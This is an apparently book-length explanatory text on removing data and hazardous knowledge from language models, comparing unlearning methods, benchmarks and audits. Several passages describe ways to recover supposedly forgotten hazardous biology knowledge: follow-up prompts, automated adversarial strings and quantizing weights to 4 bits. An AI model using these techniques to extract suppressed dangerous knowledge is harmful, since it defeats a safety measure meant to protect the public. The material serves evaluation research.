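*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to give each data owner a removable part of the model. Each owner takes a copy of a 7-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. The owner then trains an *expert*, a set of additional weights, on its own data while the public model's weights stay fixed. The owners hand over their experts but not their data. In the combined model, a *router* selects which experts process each token. An owner's data can later be removed without retraining by deleting that owner's expert and its entry in the router.

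Shi and colleagues built a version with seven such experts, including news, code and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 points across 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When they removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles, but its performance on other tasks hardly changed.

Keeping the data apart lowered quality somewhat. In a smaller comparison, the combined model scored 47.8, while a model trained without restrictions on all the same data scored 51.5 but used twice as much computation. An unrestricted model trained with the same computation as the combined model, but on half the data, scored 46.3. The full version of the combined model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token, while the public model has 7 billion.

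Deleting an expert removes a whole collection. If a newspaper reader wants just one article gone, the news owner has to retrain its expert on 50 billion tokens. If the article is also in the public text, deleting the news expert does not remove the article's influence. Shi and colleagues designed their datasets not to overlap, which is harder to arrange for the web at large. Their best-scoring version also tunes the router on public documents chosen because they resemble each owner's data. An owner's data therefore slightly influences the router entries that remain after its expert is deleted. A developer that wants to make the second promise strictly should leave that step out, which lowers the score by about one point.

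FlexOlmo comes from Ai2, a non-profit institute. No large developer appears to have announced a main model built with shards, replay logs or removable experts. Many large models contain experts, but developers normally train them together on all the data, so deleting one would not remove any particular document.

### Certified unlearning

*Certified unlearning* changes the finished model and comes with a proof that the result is statistically close to a model that never had the data. Training is partly random, so the definition compares probabilities. For every set O of possible models,

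Pr[unlearned model is in O] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[reference model is in O] + δ

and the same has to hold with the two models swapped. The reference model comes from a procedure that never used the forget set. With ε and δ both zero, the two are indistinguishable. With ε = 1, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 2.7, so if 1% of reference models would recite the patient's diagnosis, at most about 2.7% of unlearned models would, plus δ. As *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains, δ allows the stricter guarantee to fail with a small probability for certain unlikely events.

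The definition does not require the model to be any good. Replacing all the weights with random numbers satisfies it perfectly.

Most proofs assume that the loss is *convex*, meaning shaped like a bowl with no separate dips. The developer can then estimate how far the lowest point moves when some data are removed, and add enough random noise to hide the error in that estimate. Neural networks violate this assumption and the similar one behind influence functions. *SoK* (2026), a survey, calls the lack of convexity a key barrier to certified unlearning. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) says its theorems should extend to some losses that are bowl-shaped only near the trained model, but leaves open whether transformers, the type of network behind language models, meet even that condition.

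In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) present a method that requires no assumption about the loss. They first shrink the weights if they are too large, then fine-tune on the retain set, capping the size of each gradient and adding random noise to every weight at every step. Once the noise has hidden enough of the original model, they fine-tune normally to repair the damage. Their main tests used networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. On a standard set of small photographs, the larger network got back to 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining.

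A large network needs much more noise in total. If each weight receives noise of typical size σ, the total noise vector has length about σ√d, where d is the number of weights. Going from 20,000 weights to 7 billion makes that vector nearly 600 times as long. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, tried the method on a small image transformer. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further training steps.

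Dolgova and Stich also argue that an unlearning method with this kind of certificate either produces a poor model or takes about as long as retraining. The proof covers any starting model, including one with random weights. If unlearning could turn the trained model into a good one in far fewer steps than retraining, the guarantee implies that the same few steps from random weights would give a good model nearly as often, and that would be a faster way to retrain.

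They avoid this problem by assuming that the original and retrained models lie within a certain distance of each other, and by adding noise to one block of weights at a time. Accuracy then falls much less on small image tasks. But the certificate now depends on that distance, which the developer has to estimate without doing the retraining it is trying to avoid.

It is also hard to tell how much protection a certificate gives in practice. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) looked for traces of the forget set after certified unlearning. With one method for neural networks, the audit found almost none even when the certificate guaranteed only ε = 100,000, which is too weak to offer any protection. Either the certificate greatly overstated how much could remain, or the audit was too weak to detect what did. For simple convex losses, the certified guarantee and the audit result were much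 closer.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* uses the same inequality but applies it before anyone asks for a deletion. It limits how much models trained with and without any one example can differ. In the usual method, the developer caps the size of each example's gradient, adds up the gradients of a large batch and adds noise to the total to mask each example's contribution.

Google used this protection throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion weights. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Earlier Gemma models, trained without the protection, reproduced such text at measurable rates.

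Training with differential privacy does not amount to deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that zero influence would require ε = 0 for every example, and the model could then learn nothing. Google can truthfully say that each training sequence had only a limited effect on VaultGemma, but not that a page in the training data had no effect.

The guarantee also weakens quickly with repetition, because Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count separately. By a standard formula that Koloskova and colleagues cite, k copies multiply ε by k and δ by k × e<sup>kε</sup>. For the clinic's page and its eleven near-copies, each filling one sequence, ε becomes 24 and δ about 35. A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. A tighter analysis might recover some of the guarantee, but a developer shouldn't quote "ε ≤ 2" to this patient.

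VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On a test of general knowledge, it answered 11% of the questions correctly, compared with 40% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size. Its training also took a lot of computation, because batches must be very large to keep the noise small relative to the data's contribution. It was trained for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each. By the rule above, this took about 14 times as many operations as training the 6.9-billion-weight model, which is seven times as large.

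Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes much less computation, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, and accuracy still falls. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model sorted news articles by topic with 90% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 77% with ε = 8. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 80% to 48%.

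Certified unlearning only has to hide the forget set, so it can add less noise than differential privacy, which protects everyone. When Koloskova and colleagues used both to delete the same data from the last layers of an image classifier, their unlearning method reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes, only two fewer than retraining needed. Differential privacy never exceeded 20%, even with a far weaker guarantee.

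### Waiting for the next model

Large developers train new base models regularly, so the practical compromise is to collect deletion requests and leave all the material out of the next model. Bogen and colleagues mention such batching as a way to retrain less often. If the developer would have trained the next model anyway, the requests add little work beyond finding the material.

The next model has to start from random weights, not from a checkpoint trained on the page. The developer also has to keep some record of what it removed, such as a digital fingerprint of the text, so that it can exclude the page if it reappears in the next copy of the web. Abdullah X notes a similar difficulty with replay logs, whose identifiers can themselves be personal data.

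Until then the old model stays in use, and an honest reply to the patient would say so: "We trained the current model on your page. Our next base model will start from random weights, and we will not train it on your page." The reply should also give a date for retiring the old model, though a developer that has released the weights cannot retire it.

The wait can be longer than the time between releases, because a developer has to finalize its training data months before a model comes out. Suppose it releases a new base model every July and finalizes the data in January. A person who asks in February for her data to be removed waits seventeen months for a model trained without it. In the meantime, the developer can only try to keep the old model from outputting what it learned about her.

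## Editing the weights of a finished model

The usual way to keep a finished model from outputting something is to fine-tune it briefly on the material it should forget. A developer can start soon after a request arrives, without replay logs or old checkpoints. This approach can target one patient's page or a whole field. For example, a developer might want its model to lose the virology that could help someone make a dangerous virus, but keep general biology. Its forget set might be a collection of virology papers, and its retain set a sample of other text.

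Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, describe most such methods with one formula. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights w to minimise

L(w) = L<sub>forget</sub>(w) + λ L<sub>retain</sub>(w)

The first term gets smaller as the model shows less of the forget set, and the second grows as the model gets worse on the retain set. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

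All of these methods take far less computation than retraining. Fan and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology from a Llama model with 8 billion weights in 125 steps of four passages each. If each passage had 1,000 tokens and the retain set supplied as many again, that comes to about a million tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train the first Apertus models. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) tried about 2,400 settings of seven methods on models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The search took about 2,000 chip-hours, or about 50 chip-minutes per setting. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues needed 15,600 chip-hours to train one model with 6.9 billion weights.

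### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent has the simplest objective, with no retain term at all:

L<sub>GA</sub> = E<sub>F</sub>[log p(y | x)]

Here x is a question or the text so far, y is the answer or continuation in the forget set, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y. E<sub>F</sub> means the average over the forget set. Minimising this average makes the text in the forget set less and less likely.

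This method trains the model only on the forget set, the text it is meant to unlearn. If that set consists of virology papers, each training step lowers the probability of the next token throughout the papers. Many of those tokens belong to words such as "cell", "protein" and "the", which the model also needs for general biology, and the objective has no term that preserves its ability to predict them.

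Gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of p, the probability the model gives the correct next token. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training never reaches a minimum, and the steps grow as p falls. The model computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Each step lowers the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The method therefore pushes about ten times as hard on a token the model has already unlearned as on one it still predicts with high probability.

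Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They observed it on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model cannot have read about them in pretraining. Making the retrained model for comparison also takes little compute, since researchers only repeat the fine-tuning without the chosen authors. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove two authors, the model came closest to the retrained one at the sixth step and then quickly got worse. The best stopping point varied between cases, with no pattern they could use.

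*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set, over which E<sub>R</sub> averages:

L<sub>GD</sub> = E<sub>F</sub>[log p(y | x)] − λ E<sub>R</sub>[log p(y | x)]

Each step processes two batches instead of one, so it takes about twice as much computation. The model gets worse at predicting virology papers while training on the other text. But the second term protects only what the retain set covers, and the first can still grow without limit. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues proved for a simple model that this combination can leave the edited model further from the retrained model than the original was.

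Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested a related method on hazardous knowledge. The published version of the benchmark (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Each tests knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of something dangerous, so the questions themselves reveal little that is dangerous. There is no retrained model to compare with, so researchers aim for a score of 25%, which is what guessing would get on questions with four options.

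The method, LLMU, combines gradient ascent with random answers and a term that keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original's. On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, it damaged general knowledge more than the biology knowledge it was meant to remove. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 59.5%, while accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, fell from 58.1% to 44.7%. A rating of the model's conversation fell from 7.33 to 1.00 out of 10.

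### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' own method, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), adds a brake to gradient ascent. It adapts a technique for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers, keeping only the worse ones, which here are the texts in the forget set. Its objective is

L<sub>NPO</sub> = (2/β) E<sub>F</sub>[log(1 + (p(y | x) / p<sub>0</sub>(y | x))<sup>β</sup>)]

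where p<sub>0</sub> is the original model's probability and β is a positive constant. As p approaches zero, so does this loss, and there is nothing further to gain. Each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by

W = 2p<sup>β</sup> / (p<sup>β</sup> + p<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup>)

Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and β is 0.1. At the start, p equals p<sub>0</sub>, so W is 1 and the step is plain gradient ascent. When every token is 80% as likely as it was originally, W is 0.49. When every token is half as likely, the whole answer is 2<sup>50</sup> times less likely, and W is 0.06. Training then changes that answer little and acts mainly on answers the model is still likely to give. As β approaches zero, W stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

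Zhang and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression where the examples to be forgotten overlap little, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while negative preference optimization (NPO) moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The weights still drift under NPO, but a developer has far more time to stop the process.

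NPO needs the forget set and the original model's probabilities for it. The developer can calculate these probabilities once in advance, so they add little computation. In practice, NPO also includes a retain term. When Zhang and colleagues tested methods for removing 10% of the authors in TOFU, only this version kept most of the model's usefulness while its scores on the forgotten questions did not differ significantly from the retrained model's in a statistical test. It gave fluent but wrong answers, whereas gradient ascent produced gibberish.

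NPO did less well on hazardous biology. Fan and colleagues used it to bring their Llama model down to 28% on the WMDP biology questions, close to guessing, but its MMLU accuracy was then only 46%. A model unlearned with RMU, described below, scored 27% and 60% on the same tests. When Fan and colleagues asked the NPO model about a risk of obtaining virus particles, it repeated one meaningless string. A multiple-choice test had shown only that its answer was wrong. NPO may have done worse here partly because biology papers share most of their language with text the model has to keep, whereas TOFU's forget set consists of short answers about people who appear nowhere else.

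### Redirecting activations

For each token it reads, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes it to the next layer. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside WMDP, works on these activations instead of the model's predictions:

L<sub>RMU</sub> = E<sub>F</sub>‖h − cu‖² + α E<sub>R</sub>‖h − h<sub>0</sub>‖²

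Here h stands for the activations at one chosen layer, and h<sub>0</sub> for the original model's activations there. The vector u is a random direction that the developer fixes before training. The number c sets how large the new activations should be, and α is the weight of the retain term. The first term pushes the activations for every token of a virology paper towards the same large, meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations for other text as they were. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the aim as scrambling the activations on hazardous data and leaving them unchanged elsewhere.

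Later layers then receive little usable information. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that if the activations reach that vector, the scores for the next token become random.

The developer supplies the forget set, the retain set and a frozen copy of the model. Li and colleagues calculated the loss only at the chosen layer and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it, which saves memory. On Zephyr, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell by one percentage point. On a model with 34 billion weights, biology accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, and MMLU accuracy fell by two points.

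The average score obscures larger losses in subjects close to the target. The unlearned Zephyr kept its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology, which Li and colleagues had wanted it to keep. They had collected biology texts as a retain set but found that RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles, because text too similar to the forget set can teach the model the same material again. But training with Wikipedia articles can't separate harmless virology from dangerous virology. A developer has to choose between a retain set that protects nearby knowledge and one that doesn't undo the forgetting.

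*Circuit breaking*, also known as representation rerouting, replaces RMU's fixed target. Andy Zou and colleagues proposed it in 2024. In Fan and colleagues' account, it keeps the structure of RMU but uses a different forget term:

L<sub>forget</sub> = E<sub>F</sub>[cos(h, h<sub>0</sub>)]

The cosine is 1 when the new activations point in the same direction as the original ones and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising it turns the activations on virology text away from their old direction without prescribing a new one. This interrupts the computation that used to lead from a hazardous question to its answer. Circuit breaking needs the same inputs as RMU and about as much computation per step. It also carries a similar risk for general biology, because training will also turn the activations on any text whose activations resemble those of virology papers, unless the retain set holds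 them in place. Fan and colleagues found that methods in this group generally balanced forgetting and usefulness better than NPO and its relatives, and that RMU did best within the group.

Shkabrii and colleagues measured how much RMU damages retained knowledge when the forget set and the retain set are about the same people. They taught a small model the occupation and university subject of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them. RMU reduced accuracy on those occupations to near chance, but accuracy on the same people's university subjects also fell, from 99% to 19%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Trying other layers and settings did not eliminate this loss. If all activations for questions about a person end up at one point, the later layers receive the same input whether the question is about her job or her degree.

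Their own method, PINT, kept the subjects at 97%. It reduces the statistical dependence between the last layer's activations and the next token in the forget set, so the activations can still differ from one another as long as they don't reveal the forgotten word. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, PINT lowered accuracy on the WMDP computer security questions from 53.0% to 27.6% and on MMLU by 0.2 points.

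### Forgetting against usefulness

A third benchmark, MUSE, uses real text. The forget set is Harry Potter books in one part and BBC news articles in the other. MUSE tests whether a model still reproduces the text, whether it can still answer questions about the facts in it, and how well it can answer questions about the material it should keep. Like TOFU, it comes with a retrained model.

In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) ran several methods on TOFU and MUSE, with five random seeds each. Scores in the table range from 0 to 100. "Forgotten" is the average probability of the correct answers on TOFU and knowledge of the forget set's facts on MUSE. "Kept" is general usefulness on TOFU and knowledge of the retain set on MUSE. The TOFU columns show results for removing 10% of the authors.

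| Method | TOFU: forgotten | TOFU: kept | Books: forgotten | Books: kept | News: forgotten | News: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 12 | 59 | 30 | 69 | 32 | 55 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 5 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 27 |
| NPO | 21 | 39 | 30 | 57 | 52 | 44 |
| RMU | 11 | 57 | 21 | 60 | 50 | 43 |
| BLADE | 1 | 59 | 9 | 64 | 55 | 49 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model in all three tests. With only 1% of the TOFU authors to remove, usefulness was 60, but the model still gave the correct answers an average probability of 48%. At 5%, usefulness was already down to 1.

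BLADE, the team's own method, alternates between restoring performance on the retain set and taking a small forgetting step, and stops trying to make the model forget a token once the model is uncertain enough about it. It did best on TOFU and Books. On News, though, none of these methods came near the retrained model on both measures. Gradient difference removed the right amount but lost half of what it should have kept, and the others left in much of the news they were meant to remove. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that the forget and retain sets are too alike, since both come from the BBC. On a measure of shared vocabulary that runs from 0 to 1, the News sets score 0.96 and the Books sets 0.39.

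The table shows one setting per method, and tuning can change how the methods rank. Shkabrii and colleagues compared each method's best results at every level of forgetting. When they tuned gradient ascent until the model recited the news articles no more than the retrained model did, the model kept 83% of its usefulness, compared with 68% for RMU and 91% for PINT. The harder News test uses questions about facts in the articles. Even after tuning, every method reduced the model's usefulness by at least a third before the model answered those questions as poorly as the retrained model.

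### What these objectives reward

None of the five objectives uses the retrained model. They measure only the model's predictions or activations on the forget set, and sometimes on the retain set, so a model that still has the virology in its weights but no longer uses it when given such text can score as well as one that never had it.

A collapsed model can score better on forgetting than a model retrained without the data. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked models which book by an invented author in the TOFU benchmark best reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The retrained model made up a plausible title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", while a collapsed model repeated the word "keen". On a log-likelihood score, where lower counts as better forgetting, the made-up title got −1.00 and the repeated word got −1.50. Lu and colleagues also found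 that a retrained model gives some of the forgotten answers fairly high probabilities, so pushing the probability of every answer as low as possible goes too far.

How these methods change the weights gives no assurance of removal either. RMU changes weights in only three layers. BLADE freezes every original weight and trains a small set of additional ones, about 0.2% of the total in a 7-billion-weight model. Switching off the added weights restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list as an advantage.

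The Center for AI Safety's web page *The WMDP Benchmark* nonetheless says that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether", citing tests of CUT, the forerunner of RMU. Success on such an objective can't support that statement. PINT comes with a theorem that limits how many tokens of the forget set the model can predict correctly beyond lucky guesses, but that limit, too, applies only to what the model predicts. Shkabrii and colleagues themselves warn that passing the benchmarks does not prove that nobody can recover the information.

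A developer that has only run one of these methods therefore can't promise that the material never influenced the model, or that nobody can extract it. It can report what it did and what it measured. An honest statement based on Li and colleagues' figures for Zephyr would be: "We fine-tuned this checkpoint to do badly on hazardous biology. Its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 64% to 31%; guessing would score 25%. It also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. We have not shown that fine-tuning removed the hazardous knowledge from the weights."

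## Tests of whether something has been removed

A model that scores 31% on a test of hazardous biology after unlearning may still have the knowledge. To check, researchers question it in other ways, measure the probabilities it gives to text, or examine its activations and weights.

All of these tests can disprove a promise more easily than they can support it. If a developer promises the patient that its model will not output her diagnosis, a single reply that states the diagnosis breaks the promise, but a thousand replies without it support the promise only for similar questions. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a fact that a model no longer states in one language but may still state in another, so a test in the first language alone can overstate how much the model has forgotten.

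A reply that gives her diagnosis doesn't by itself disprove removal, because a model that never trained on her page might still infer or guess that she has epilepsy. The reply is evidence against removal only if a model trained without the forget set would be unlikely to give it. Suppose the page also listed a random ten-digit patient number. A model that had never seen the number would guess it about once in ten billion attempts, so one reply containing it would disprove removal, unless the number also appeared elsewhere in the training data.

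### Direct and indirect questions

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run, but their results are easy to misread. Testers usually record the option the model scores highest, without having it write an answer. Fan and colleagues compared multiple-choice results with free-form answers for 12 unlearning methods. Models unlearned with RMU and NPO could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but differ widely in how closely their written answers still matched the correct ones. Multiple choice can also understate forgetting, because some methods train a model to reply "I don't know" and the test has no way to record that reply.

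Testers also need questions that the developer did not use for unlearning, since the model may have learned only to fail the ones that were used. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, retested common methods with new questions on models that handle both images and text, and found that the results differed substantially from those on the old questions. Tests also need to cover people and things not named in the removal request. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, show that unlearning can damage the model's knowledge of these, and that a developer who tests only what the request named can miss this damage and record a success.

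Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, tested for the same fact with less direct questions. They asked a Llama model with 8 billion weights what it knew about a person, such as Stephen King, and then about the books and characters it had mentioned. They built a network of linked facts from its answers and used it to generate questions. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one step. Asking for the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance takes two, because the model has to identify the book first. A three-step question describes Torrance only as the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel. The table shows accuracy before unlearning and average accuracy afterward across 12 unlearning methods.

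| Steps in the question | Original model | After unlearning | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6% | 20.1% | 20% |
| Two | 97.2% | 27.0% | 28% |
| Three | 84.1% | 33.9% | 40% |

The original model does worse on longer questions, but after unlearning with any of the 12 methods, it answered them correctly more often than shorter ones. Replacing the intermediate names with aliases raised accuracy on two-step questions by another 2.4 points. Shah and colleagues decoded the activations to look for a reason. For a one-step question, the model mostly identified the author in its middle layers. For a two-step question, it identified the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. They suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the usual path to an answer and leaves the later path working. Their approach works best for famous people, because models answer inconsistently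 about specialised subjects such as hazardous biology, making it hard to build the network of facts.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that a fact that seems erased can be inferred from related facts in the model, even when the model assigns those related facts low confidence. Such an inference would fail a patient who wants her diagnosis kept secret, but the developer may still have removed her page, because a model retrained without it might contain the same related facts.

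Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that reads images could still name three celebrities from photographs after unlearning (*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*). They used the original question, a paraphrase, a yes-or-no question, and a hint that described the person without giving the name. From these tests and others that retrained the models, they conclude that many unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of fully removing it.

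### Follow-up questions

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, questioned a model's first answers to the WMDP biology questions, as chatbot users often do. They either asked the model to reconsider, without saying whether it was right, or told it that a wrong answer was wrong and barred it from choosing that option again. The last column of the table gives accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test. All figures are for a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

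| Method | First answer correct | Correct after reconsidering | Wrong answers corrected once barred | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67% | 66% | 49% | 57% |
| Gradient ascent | 25% | 41% | 68% | 25% |
| NPO | 25% | 48% | 60% | 28% |
| RMU | 27% | 27% | 37% | 55% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 33% | 25% |

Asking the NPO model to reconsider nearly doubled its accuracy on biology questions, though its first answers suggested it knew no biology. When it could not repeat a wrong answer, it picked the right one from the remaining three 60% of the time, which a model without the knowledge could not do. The original model's 49% is lower because it covers only the questions that model first got wrong, which were harder. Perhaps unlearning left the NPO model favouring one option letter whatever the question, which would also explain its near-chance score on general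 knowledge.

RMU did much better. Pan and Wang suspect that RMU made the model rigid, because the model changed only 18% of its wrong answers when told that they were wrong. But rigidity can't explain why the model still scored close to chance when its first answer was barred and it had to choose another option.

Earlier conversation had a smaller effect. After multiple-choice questions about sociology, with corrections, the NPO model's biology accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. Its general knowledge score also rose, from 28% to 36%, so the conversation seems to have partly repaired a damaged model. For RMU, a conversation about the forbidden biology reduced the general knowledge score from 55% to 23%. A user who had asked about viruses might get poor answers about other subjects.

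The harshest test is a computer search for strings of text that make a model give an answer it was trained to forget. The search uses the model's weights but does not change them. Fan and colleagues found that models trained with RMU and related methods were generally vulnerable to such strings, although RMU had held up against Pan and Wang's follow-ups. Models trained with NPO and other methods related to gradient ascent resisted better, possibly because they had lost some of their ability to write any answer.

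### What 3,000 clean replies show

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 questions at random from those that users might ask about the patient, collects one reply to each, and finds no leak. If each reply leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>

If a model's leak rate is 0.1%, the chance of getting 3,000 clean replies out of 3,000 is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. The chance is smaller for any higher leak rate, so a tester who gets this result can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n clean replies out of n give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the leak rate.

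A leak rate of 0.1% would still produce about 1,000 leaks in a million similar queries. The true number may be zero, but this test can't distinguish the two cases. Lowering the bound to one leak in a million queries would take about three million replies without a leak.

The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every leak. If the software that checks the replies detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Repeating questions can raise the bound much more. A tester who asks 30 questions 100 times each also collects 3,000 replies, but if each question either always leaks or never does, these amount to only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5%.

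Even with 3,000 independent replies, the bound applies only to the kinds of query tested. If every question was direct, it doesn't cover two-step questions or conversations in which the user asks the model to reconsider. Attackers also search for questions that work rather than drawing them at random.

### Membership inference and the retrained model

*Membership inference* means trying to tell whether a document was in a model's training data. A common method looks at the tokens in the document to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities, and training on the text raises those probabilities. Researchers often score such a method by its *AUC*, the share of pairs of one training document and one unseen document in which the method rates the training document as more familiar. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

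In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the AUC for the forget set on a model with 6 billion weights. It was 71% before unlearning, 62% after NPO and 41% after gradient ascent. Even an AUC of 71% is weak evidence about any single page, because the method gets 29% of the pairs wrong.

A very low AUC is no better than a high one, because someone can simply reverse the guess. In a test on mathematics data, gradient ascent lowered the AUC of a 7-billion-weight model from 99.3% to 0.9%, so reversing the guess identifies the forgotten documents in 99% of the pairs. The model had also stopped solving mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues warn that the AUC alone can mislead.

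A membership inference test can also mislead because the documents used in training and those held out may differ in date or subject, and the test may detect that difference instead of membership. MUSE, the benchmark of books and news, therefore compares the unlearned model's AUC with that of a model retrained without the removed documents, and the ideal difference is zero. The retrained model similarly shows how many correct answers to expect if the removal worked.

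A clear difference from the retrained model refutes retrain equivalence, provided it is larger than the difference between two retrained models. Similar results support equivalence only on the inputs the tester compared. Researchers mostly make this comparison with facts they added to a model by fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues criticise benchmarks for relying on such facts rather than real-world knowledge from pretraining. A developer that could afford to retrain its main model for a comparison could release the retrained model instead.

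### Activations and compressed weights

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. If the probe can recover the forgotten information, the model may still be computing it without using it in its replies. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) applied probes to image models on seven datasets. After a method had stopped a model from naming a category of image, a probe could often still recognise the category from the model's activations.

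This alone doesn't disprove removal. A model that never trained on pictures of zebras will still respond differently to zebras and horses, because they look different, and a probe can learn to use that difference. The paper therefore measures how much more a probe can read from the unlearned model than from a retrained one. Its probes are linear, meaning they only add up weighted activations. A more complex probe might find more, so the result is a lower limit.

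Xu and colleagues compared the activations of language models before and after unlearning. In some models, accuracy collapsed but the main patterns in the activations remained. In others, the patterns also changed substantially. Accuracy and membership inference gave similar results for both groups, so a developer could not have used either to determine which kind of model it had.

Compressing the weights can expose knowledge without any classifier. *Quantization* rounds each weight to one of a small number of values so that the model needs less memory. With N bits per weight, a common formula is

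Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2<sup>N−1</sup>

where max|w| is the largest weight in a block, ignoring signs. Suppose the largest is 0.8, and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.234 to 0.226. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.1 and both values become 0.2, which undoes the change. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two stay apart, at about 0.231 and 0.225.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that this happens in real models. They used MUSE to test gradient ascent and NPO with terms that protect other knowledge. The unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. In one test on the Harry Potter books, the figure rose from 13% to 89%. Rounding adds no information about Harry Potter, so the weights must already have held it. To avoid damaging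 the model, unlearning typically uses learning rates at least ten times smaller than ordinary training does, and many of the changes to the weights are too small to survive rounding. Larger learning rates help, but they damage other abilities and make the outcome sensitive to the exact settings.

In later tests on hazardous knowledge, Fan and colleagues rounded models to 4 bits after unlearning WMDP biology, and the knowledge did not return as it had for the books. Models unlearned with methods related to gradient ascent hardly changed. Those unlearned with RMU and similar methods did worse on hazardous questions, but their general knowledge fell even more. Testers could mistake the lower hazardous score for better forgetting, so Fan and colleagues recommend measuring both hazardous and general knowledge. Many people run open-weight models in compressed form, so testing only the full-precision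 checkpoint does not cover the versions they use.

### What an outside auditor can check

An auditor who can only send queries can disprove the promise "This model will not output it" or put an upper bound on the leak rate for a stated kind of question. But the auditor can't tell whether the weights or a filter kept the material out of a reply, and the developer may change either the next day. If the interface also returns token probabilities, the auditor can attempt membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data.

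An auditor who has the weights can run the model without its filters, calculate how likely it is to produce a given passage, train probes, test compressed versions, and check whether further training brings back removed material. The auditor still has to confirm that these are the weights the developer uses.

Training records let an auditor search for the patient's page and its near-copies, and see which checkpoint training started from. But these records come from the developer, who has an interest in the result.

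### Forged training histories

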